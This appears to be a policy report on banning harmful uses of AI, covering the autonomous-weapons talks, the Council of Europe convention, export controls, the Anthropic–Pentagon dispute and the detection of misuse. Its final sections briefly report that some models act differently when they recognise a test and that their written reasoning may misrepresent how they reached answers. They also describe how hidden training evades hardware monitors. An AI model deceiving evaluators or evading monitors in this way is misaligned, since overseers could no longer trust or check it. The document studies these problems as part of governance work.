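| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

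Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation said Moscow had not instructed the delegation to agree to any negotiations.

The change of verb may matter less than it seems. The expert group's 2021 mandate already asked it to "elaborate" possible measures, according to GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), and no treaty resulted. But in 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's own urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and adopted the convention in 2024.

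Losing the words "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because the mandate no longer specifies what kind of document the group should write or what it should contain. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that states will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the drafting. Any party therefore has two chances to block binding rules, first in the expert group and then when the parties consider its work.

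### The arguments for and against

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to these weapons, and sees no convincing case for extra restrictions. It also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can reduce harm in war, presumably because a more accurate weapon hits fewer bystanders.

Militaries have other reasons to want autonomous weapons. A pilot can't steer a drone by radio if the enemy jams the signal, but a drone that recognises targets itself can still finish the attack. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a missile, too little time for an officer to approve each shot. A country that gave up such weapons on its own could lose battles to one that kept them.

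The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its position has hardened since 2022, when it was one of 70 countries that favoured limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". NV reports that American forces used a chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If a person approved each strike, the chatbot would fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the figure shows how quickly AI can identify targets.

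Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Austria fears that without common rules each country will interpret those laws in its own way. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, pointed out that the technology is spreading beyond a few advanced states, but he also wanted rules that assure governments "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests".

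The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president also make a moral argument. In August they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target people on their own, Common Dreams reports. This objection would apply even if the machines were more accurate than soldiers.

Russia is right that no army may lawfully use an indiscriminate weapon, autonomous or not. But existing law gives no figure for how reliably a machine must recognise a tank, and each government judges its own weapons in private. The claim that autonomy protects civilians also depends on reliability, so it is odd that Russia and the United States removed the word "reliability" from the draft. They may have worried that nobody had agreed how to measure it.

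Some states don't fit into one camp. China supports developing rules within the CCW if everyone agrees on the mandate. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) argues that the debate is wrongly seen as a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one. The November mandate allows a mixture of commitments but gives governments little reason to hurry.

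### Other ways to make a treaty

Stop Killer Robots points to an unused shortcut in Article 8 of the CCW. Any party may propose a new protocol, and a majority of the parties can call a conference to discuss it. The 66 parties ready to negotiate would be just enough. But Article 8 requires the "full participation" of the states at the conference in agreeing a protocol, which the parties have treated as consensus. The majority could therefore probably start talks this way, but not adopt a protocol if any state at the conference objected.

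The alternatives outside the CCW all have precedents:

| Route | Precedent | Time to agree on a text | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly vote | Treaty banning nuclear weapons, 2017 | Under 7 months | Every nuclear-armed state |
| Willing states | Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | 15 months | The United States, Russia and China, among others |
| Leading powers | Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | 10 days, after years of stalled talks | France and China |

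States could negotiate a ban through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot stop it. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Five days later, supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia never signed it, and the United States signed and later announced that it would not ratify it.

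In June 2026 the Assembly held the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, a broader subject than autonomous weapons, as Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain*. The United States did not attend.

States that want a ban can negotiate a treaty among themselves. Norway began such talks on cluster munitions in 2007, following the model of the landmine treaty, after states had failed to agree on these weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Willing states can write a strong ban because they need not persuade the others, but the others can go on using the weapon. A July 2026 working paper for the review of the Convention on Cluster Munitions reports that states are joining more slowly, one has withdrawn, and states outside the treaty continue to use, produce and transfer the weapons. It also says the convention has helped strengthen the norm against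 them.

Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons will depend on what the CCW produces by 2028 and on whether the majority is willing to leave (Deen 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

A ban could start with a deal among leading powers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 nuclear test ban among themselves and then invited other countries to join. For autonomous weapons, a deal among the United States, China and Russia would cover the largest arsenals and address each country's fear that it alone would be restrained. It would not cover armed groups or the many other countries that build or buy cheap drones, and those countries might resent rules they had no part in writing. It would also require agreement from the governments that have been hardest to persuade.

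Even voluntary rules may not win wide support. Hiebert reports that only 35 of 85 countries signed the latest international declaration on military AI.

The best route to a ban depends on which use of autonomous weapons it is meant to prevent. A treaty among willing states could still somewhat limit the use of weapons that target people, by making them harder to buy and to justify publicly. It would do much less to prevent fast, automated exchanges of fire between major powers, because those powers would not have joined it.

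### The wider politics in late 2026

Disagreement about international control extends to civilian AI. At the General Assembly in September, President Donald Trump rejected outright what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Guterres called in the same debate for a shared framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. President Emmanuel Macron of France asked for more cooperation on AI in defence and cybersecurity, but said France would take part in the race to build the most advanced models.

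Guterres set a one-year deadline in November for this framework. He wants it to be open to all countries, Euronews reports. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Governments could also agree to a framework for managing risks without banning any particular use.

Russia and the United States worked together against binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States objected to the November resolution that Russia drafted on civilian AI. Even if both countries accepted a ban on using AI to make nerve agents, the American objection to global control could make it hard to give an international body the power to enforce the ban.

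## How a ban reaches companies, users and exporters

A treaty that bans a harmful use of AI binds governments, but companies build and sell most advanced AI. Each government therefore has to pass a law that puts a duty on the developer of a model, the business that builds a product on it, or the person who uses the product. Governments can also control what companies sell abroad, and some developers ban certain uses in their contracts.

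### From the treaty to the user

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty ban usually reaches people and companies. Each party must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, including companies, to do what the treaty forbids governments to do, and must apply that law to its own citizens abroad. It must also set up a national authority. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 punishes making or using a chemical weapon with up to life in prison.

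Suppose a similar treaty banned the use of AI to make nerve agents. A Canadian developer trains a general-purpose model, a French firm builds a chemistry assistant on it, and a customer in a third country uses the assistant to plan an attack. Each country would need a law that covers the party based there. The customer knows the purpose, but the French firm may see only a series of chemistry questions, and the Canadian developer may see only heavy traffic from the French firm. If suppliers are liable only for what they know, the customer may be the only one who has broken the law.

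If the third country never joined the treaty, Canada and France can cut off the customer but probably cannot arrest him. Or it may have joined but not passed a law to enforce the treaty. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law automatically, but prosecutors still usually need a statute that defines the crime and the penalty. More than 25 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, dozens of its parties still lacked laws covering all its main requirements.

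A court may also read the law more narrowly than the treaty. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had charged a woman under the American law that implements the convention, after she spread irritant chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover. The law's wording arguably covered her because she had no peaceful purpose, but the Supreme Court overturned her conviction, finding that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach local assaults. Judges might likewise decide that a ban on AI-assisted chemical weapons does not cover someone who asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour.

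An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies to companies without a separate national law. Member states must still appoint enforcers, and some were late in doing so for the nudification ban.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The treaty is a framework convention. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this kind of treaty sets out broad principles and leaves states to decide how to apply them. The experts who first proposed the treaty thought that detailed duties might be premature, discourage states from joining and hold back innovation.

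Parties to the treaty must make sure AI activities are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, discrimination, privacy and reliability, and let people challenge decisions that violate their rights. They must also have a system for managing risks, which should include testing before first use where appropriate. These duties cover some accidents as well as misuse, though in very general terms. The treaty has no risk tiers or list of banned uses.

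The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. According to the treaty's page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU chose the first and will carry it out through the AI Act.

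Suppose a city housing office and a private landlord use the same software to screen tenants. If Norway and Ukraine were both parties, the treaty would apply in full to the housing office in either country. Norway would also have to apply the treaty's principles to the landlord, but Ukraine might choose milder measures. Stoyanova notes that the treaty's explanatory report allows voluntary measures and does not always require new legislation.

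The 2022 draft covered public and private actors alike. Negotiators dropped this equal coverage in 2023, along with several rights for people affected by AI, such as a right to human review. Critics blamed the United States and other non-members for weakening the text, but this is hard to check because governments' positions are confidential. Stoyanova thinks that the final version still obliges states to regulate companies, and that the two options are hard to tell apart in practice.

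A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, as long as those activities are consistent with international law and respect its democratic institutions. The treaty excludes national defence entirely, much as the EU AI Act excludes military systems. It also mostly excludes research and development until someone makes the resulting system available for use.

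Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Every party must therefore consider the question, but none has to adopt a ban. Two governments that study live facial recognition would both comply, even if only one banned it.

Each party must have an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. There are no international inspectors or penalties. Governments cannot use reservations to exempt themselves, apart from a limited one available to federal states, but the text leaves them so much choice that few would need to.

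By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The treaty can enter into force only after a waiting period of at least three months from the fifth ratification, so the earliest possible date is February 2027. American membership would also require the Senate's consent, as the R Street Institute pointed out in 2024, and President Trump's rejection of international control over AI makes that unlikely for now. China took no part in drafting the treaty, so it could join only after entry into force, by invitation and with every party's consent.

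### Export controls, step by step

Exporters in many countries already have to consider what a foreign customer will do with a product. They must get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Much of this system comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agrees on lists of weapons and of civilian items with military uses. The lists are not legally binding, but members write them into national law.

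An exporter first checks the lists, which describe items by technical specifications. According to a 2026 SIPRI analysis by Kolja Brockmann, software can be listed by name, or it can be covered because it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technical information is covered if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the controlled level of performance. Exporters often need a licence for listed items even if the customer is harmless.

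If the item is not listed, a *catch-all control* may still apply because of its end use, meaning what the final user will do with it. SIPRI describes two main triggers: use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that deliver them, and military use in a country under a UN arms embargo.

Whether the catch-all applies depends on what the exporter knows. Under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, the exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it that the item may be for a forbidden end use. If the exporter finds out for itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may extend these duties to exporters that have only grounds for suspicion. American rules treat awareness of a high probability of such a use as knowledge, and an exporter cannot escape them by deliberately ignoring warning signs.

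To get a licence, the exporter tells the authorities who the customer is and what the item is for, often with a signed statement from the customer. Officials can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse.

Suppose a German company sells software that predicts how toxic a new pesticide will be, and the software is not on the export control list. The company can send a copy to a foreign pesticide maker without a licence. If the customer then asks for a version that searches for compounds deadly to humans, the company has to notify the authorities. If German intelligence discovers that the customer is a front for a weapons programme, officials can inform the company, which then needs a licence even if it suspected nothing. If the customer hides its purpose and nobody finds out, the sale is legal.

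A catch-all control works like the Chemical Weapons Convention's purpose test, except that it makes the seller responsible for the buyer's purpose. States can extend catch-all controls to other harms. The EU regulation already has a similar rule for unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer intends to use for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

### Why AI fits the export rules badly

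SIPRI considers algorithms, training data and trained models separately. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely count as "required" for a weapon, even if the finished model did. The intended use of training data becomes clearer as people select and label it. Holiday photographs could help train many kinds of model, while 50,000 drone images with every tank outlined suggest a narrower aim. Arms makers often commission their own data sets, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is specially designed for a weapon.

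A general-purpose model is much harder to classify. An army can build an off-the-shelf model into a targeting system, and an airline can use the same model to answer customers' questions. SIPRI argues that controls could not cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

Officials also have trouble detecting these exports, because a model crosses a border as a file, with no shipment for customs officers to inspect. They have to rely on investigations, such as audits of a company's computers. Some researchers may not realise that sharing a model with a colleague abroad can make them exporters.

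Licensing officers also lack agreed rules about which military uses of AI are unacceptable. They know to refuse a sale to a nerve agent programme because treaties ban such weapons, but no comparable treaty covers software that recommends targets. SIPRI suggests that governments name the end uses that should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to export control lists. A government could name these end uses without waiting for a treaty, but a buyer might then turn to a country with looser rules.

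**Remote access.** Most people who use a powerful model never receive a copy of it. They send a question to the developer's server, and only the answer crosses the border. American officials have long held that letting a foreign customer run software on an American server is not in itself an export of that software. An answer that contained controlled weapons information might count as an export, but the developer would have to notice it among millions of others. American law partly fills this gap by forbidding Americans to knowingly support foreign nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes without a licence, even if they export nothing. Remote access also helps enforcement, because the developer can close a user's account.

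**Open release.** Export rules generally exempt software and information in the public domain. A developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has no particular customer to check, and an army under embargo can download them too.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the US export control list but left out openly published ones. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. A catch-all control can therefore stop exporters from knowingly selling a custom-built tool, but it does little about general-purpose models that people use remotely or download freely.

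### Bans that companies write themselves

AI developers also ban uses through *usage policies*, the terms that customers accept when they sign up. A company can forbid its customers to design weapons or stalk people, and cut off those who do. The policy can apply in countries that have not joined a treaty, and the company can update it in a day. Developers enforce these policies by training models to refuse some requests and by monitoring how people use them.

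These bans last only as long as the company wants them to. It can drop a rule under commercial pressure or make an exception for an important customer. People it turns away may find a competitor with looser terms. If the company has published its model's weights, it can sue someone who breaks the licence but cannot take the model back.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two such bans. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024.

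According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's policy for military customers was looser than its ordinary one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

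In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a risk to the department's supply chain, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that could force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as essential to national security.

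Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. The department made its formal determination on 3 March and on 6 March ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

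#### Two rulings

The company went to two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On 27 August the California court ruled mostly in the company's favour. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had broken the statute on military supply chains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

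After the second ruling, the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. The California ruling had rejected the wider boycott. The designation at issue in Washington could also lead other parts of the government to exclude Anthropic, according to heise's April article *Anthropic vs. Pentagon*. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

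#### Who should decide

The government's main argument is that command of the military lies with the president and the department, "not with a technology company". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said this in April when he welcomed the Washington court's refusal to pause the designation while the case continued. Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected leaders answer to voters for how they fight a war. A commander might also worry that a supplier who objects to a mission could interfere with it.

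The California case offered little evidence for that last worry. The government first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude after installing it, but later largely dropped this claim. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Judge Lin also noted that the department kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after the designation.

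Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it was concerned that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the Washington court the department could simply decline to buy the product.

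The two bans therefore covered accidents as well as misuse. Manufacturers often warn customers not to use a product for a job it cannot do safely, and a usage policy can do the same for AI. A company's power to decide which surveillance a government may carry out is harder to defend, though the government is still free to buy from another supplier.

Neither ruling decided whether the military may use AI for autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. The department's "all lawful uses" clause allows any use the law allows, so if Congress banned one of these uses, perhaps to carry out a treaty, the clause would exclude it for every supplier. Without such a law, Anthropic's refusal denies the department only Anthropic's model. Hegseth told the company in February that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised these concerns.

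## How forbidden uses are detected and deliberate misuse deterred

Bans suit deliberate misuse because the offender chooses a harmful purpose and could choose differently. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain in which someone obtains the AI and whatever else the plan needs, carries out the plan and causes harm, and others then respond.

A ban can stop misuse at more than one point. The threat of punishment may deter a person from trying. If it doesn't, the model can refuse the request, which works even if the person has never heard of the law. Courts can also punish failed attempts, as they do with attempted murder.

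### When a penalty deters

Someone who weighs the costs and benefits of breaking a ban will obey it if

expected gain < probability of detection × penalty.

"Detection" has to mean being caught and punished, since an offender loses nothing if the authorities notice a breach but cannot prove it.

For a company with an annual turnover of €1 billion, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for a banned practice would be 7% of turnover, or €70 million. The expected penalty is €7 million if the authorities catch and fully punish one breach in ten, and €35 million if they catch and fully punish half.

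Suppose the company expects to make €20 million from a forbidden product. At the 10% detection rate, it still gains €13 million on average, so the fine does not deter it. At 50%, it loses €15 million on average. It breaks even at a detection rate of about 29%. To deter the company at 10%, the fine would have to exceed €200 million, or 20% of its turnover.

In practice, regulators may impose much less than the maximum fine, and a manager who collects a bonus this year may not worry about a fine in five years. But a company that is caught also loses the product and some customers, and may lose a lawsuit.

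An AI model's refusals reduce the expected gain from breaking the ban. If the company's product depends on another firm's model, and that model blocks half of the forbidden work, the expected gain might fall to €10 million. A detection rate of just over 14% would then be enough to deter the company. Even safeguards that are far from perfect can therefore make a weakly enforced ban more effective.

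### Who would notice a breach

Governments have so far paid little attention to detection in their rules. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions, 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Among the rest, over half rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, 30% do not name the monitor, and only 14%, or about eight prohibitions, name an outsider, such as the police in Taiwan or a purchasing ministry in Japan.

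Absolute bans, the strictest rules, are the most likely to lack a detection mechanism, and 27 of the 39 name none. Schwab and colleagues explain that most absolute bans come from criminal law or ethics charters, where enforcement depends on the police, on people who complain, or on the offender's fear of a bad name. Conditional bans are more often part of regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

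The study covers what the texts contain, not whether anyone detects breaches in practice. Laws against murder don't usually specify how murders will be detected, but the police can still investigate because a murder leaves a body or a missing person. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent may leave traces only on their own computer and the developer's server, where ordinary policing is unlikely to find them.

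### What developers see

Developers are often the first to have evidence of misuse, because users' requests pass through their servers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user is. The company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to improve its safeguards.

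Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total is a poor measure of serious misuse because it covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. A later Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but it includes only cases with enough detail to study.

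Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. An espionage group that the company links to Russia used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real people in two weeks. An Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces, as Basu (2026) reports in *Anthropic report*. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign that had used ChatGPT.

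In each of these cases, the developer found people using AI for a purpose that a treaty could plausibly forbid. But closing an account may not end an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different parts of the work. Each developer then sees only its own part. The Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that much of what the centre published was apparently original research. Its local employees did not seem to know they were working for Russians.

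Offenders can also hide by using other people's accounts, or replace accounts that are banned. Anthropic found criminals who used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another case, it banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to operators at Alibaba, who were copying Claude's abilities into their own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

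These reports cannot be used to calculate the detection rate in the deterrence formula, because developers choose which cases to publish and nobody knows how much misuse they fail to detect.

When breaches are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot and 100 of them break a ban. A filter that catches 99% of the illegal conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others will flag 99 real breaches and about 100,000 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at a user's behaviour over many requests, which helps because a novelist is less likely than a poisoner to keep asking for laboratory details.

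They also point out that detection works better when offenders don't know how it works, just as drivers slow down in more places when they don't know where the speed cameras are. This is awkward for a treaty, because governments would want proof that other countries' companies are looking for breaches properly, but a filter becomes easier to evade as more people learn how it works.

### Other observers

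Governments could look for breaches in several other ways, which rely on different evidence.

| Observer | Evidence | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Developers monitoring accounts | Requests, answers, payment and login data | Other companies' models, downloaded models, false identities, hidden purposes |
| Authorities receiving incident reports | Harm that has already happened | Failed attempts, secret uses, companies with no duty to report |
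| Whistleblowers and staff in interviews | What employees know | Small, loyal teams and people working alone |
| Inspectors | Records, safeguards and equipment at sites they can enter | Undeclared sites, copies held elsewhere, later changes to software |
| Intelligence agencies | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked computers | Well-kept secrets, and evidence they cannot share |
| Devices monitoring chips | Power use, data traffic, records of computation | Unmonitored chips, small jobs, the user's purpose |

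An enforceable duty to report incidents needs a recipient, a definition of what to report, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions with both a deadline and a penalty. Two are in EU law, and the third covers only the Brazilian judiciary. Outside the EU, no AI provider in their sample has a binding duty in force to report serious incidents.

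The provisions also contain no duty to report near misses. This is a serious gap for misuse, because near misses include cases where a chatbot refuses to help a would-be poisoner. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but largely by its own choice, and it expects AI providers to keep seeing threats that governments and international bodies cannot. A treaty could require developers to report serious attempts that they block. The threshold would need to be high to avoid sending the police many reports about harmless users, such as novelists researching a plot.

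Whistleblowers are most useful when a breach involves many people. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) studied ways to check rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They think whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation, since they need no new technology. The value of these programmes depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal those people are. A small team using one copy of a model may have nobody who could report it, but a secret project that fills a data centre will probably have electricians, engineers and managers who could.

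Inspectors could check whether a developer keeps proper records and whether its filters work, much as chemical inspectors compare a plant with its declaration. But they would not learn from visiting the developer what a defence ministry does with its own copy of the model. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. He also cites the START treaties as an encouraging precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under them despite deep distrust.

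Intelligence agencies can look in places inspectors cannot go, and a state can use them without anyone's consent. But their evidence is harder to use, because a government may lose its source if it publishes an intercepted message and may not be believed if it keeps the message secret.

### Checking what chips are doing

Researchers are also working on ways to monitor the chips in AI data centres. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the operator declares what its chips have been doing. Checkers confirm that the declaration is accurate and that the declared work follows the rules. They also make sure that no chips did undeclared work, in known or hidden data centres.

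Evidence of how a state uses its AI chips could come from security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, or sensors that measure something like power use. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident that others were following rules on large-scale AI. But a determined state could probably get around the devices until researchers solve several technical problems.

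Some of that research is under way. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had systematically tested whether software could recognise AI training when an operator tried to disguise it. Two months later, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* described such a test, using readings that the chips already provide. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used recordings of one chip's power use, including 680 five-second samples of work designed to mislead the checker. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, used recordings in which someone had hidden training inside a declared service for users.

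All these methods aim to identify what *kind* of work a chip is doing, such as training a model, running one or simulating the climate. Enforcing a treaty that limited training would require this information, but it is of little help in enforcing a ban on uses.

#### The same computation, two purposes

A language model answers a question by turning the words into numbers and combining them with its weights through many multiplications and additions. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker may plan to use the answer differently, but if they send the same question to the same model, the chips do essentially the same arithmetic, so inspectors can't distinguish the two uses with a power meter.

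*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) separates evidence of what a group of chips ran from the judgement of whether that use was allowed, and deals only with the evidence. It notes that computing power has many more legitimate uses than nuclear material or even DNA synthesis machines.

Where a treaty restricts training, engineers can sometimes build the restriction into the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests limiting how fast chips exchange data, so that they can serve users but cannot train a large model. Under this proposal, the chips would have to be switched off if checks gave too little assurance of compliance. This method could not enforce a ban on particular uses, because a limit on data speeds cannot distinguish lawful answers from unlawful ones.

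Monitors could read the questions and answers instead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running classifiers over everything that users and models write on monitored chips to find forbidden research. Such a system might catch people who openly ask for something illegal. However, running a model takes relatively few chips, so the monitors would have to cover almost every group of chips that could run one. They would also read many private conversations, and some governments would be tempted to search them for things the treaty doesn't forbid.

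Even the full text may not reveal the purpose. The dating app studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and Anthropic found that no single conversation showed either the deception or how the studio made money.

Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude to redesign toxins. Their work was part of state-supported programmes and had a largely medical aim, but the same methods could produce painkillers or poisons. Anthropic's biology filter let most of their requests through because it was designed to stop novices from making known weapons. The company banned the researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for their biology work. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such specialised work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

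The evidence that settles whether someone has put AI to a forbidden use is often outside the AI system. A design for a toxin can hurt people only if someone makes the toxin, so Anderljung and Hazell want companies that synthesise chemicals to screen orders and cooperate with the police.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Another proposal would build the ban into the software that governments use. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents (systems that can carry out long tasks on their own) that would obey their government unless an order breached a particular treaty.

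Suppose a treaty forbids using AI to attack hospitals, and a defence ministry tells its agent to shut down an enemy city's hospital computers. Before acting, the agent would look for treaty provisions that the order might breach and interpret them. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the attack was to breach the treaty, and refuse if the risk was higher than the parties had agreed to accept.

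Other countries might then need fewer intrusive inspections, because they could rely partly on how the agent was built. The proposal also addresses the danger of AI agents carrying out illegal orders, a danger that will grow if AI takes over more official work. A human official may refuse such an order or tell a journalist about it, but an agent trained only to obey would probably do neither. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

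AI systems may already have enough legal knowledge. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition. The judges gave the arguments average to superior scores but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation and clarity.

Ensuring that an agent will apply the law honestly is harder. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and their written reasoning may misrepresent how they reached an answer. In one experiment, models correctly described how lawyers establish a rule of customary international law, but then relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit groups. An agent might also favour interpretations that suit its own government, and two countries' agents might read the same clause in opposite ways. The parties could test the agents together until everyone accepts their decisions, even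 if nobody can confirm how they reason.

But a state that wanted to cheat could replace the agent after the test, as it could any other inspected software, or give the forbidden task to a person. It could also lie to the obedient agent by describing the hospital as a military headquarters. The proposal covers only agents that governments deploy, so it would not stop a criminal.

Treaty-following agents could still help governments that intend to keep their promises but worry that a reckless official or an overeager AI system might break them. The other parties would still need inspections and intelligence to detect governments that intend to cheat.

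### Where deterrence runs out

If a government breaks the ban itself, its officials are unlikely to face prosecution at home, and other states have to decide whether to impose sanctions. Barnett argues that states are deterred only if they expect both detection and consequences, and that leaders may be unwilling to impose the consequences. Trade sanctions may also do little to deter a government that expects a very large gain, such as winning a war with the help of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Anthropic could close the accounts of the espionage group it linked to Russia, but if the Russian government supported the group, it would be very unlikely to prosecute the members.

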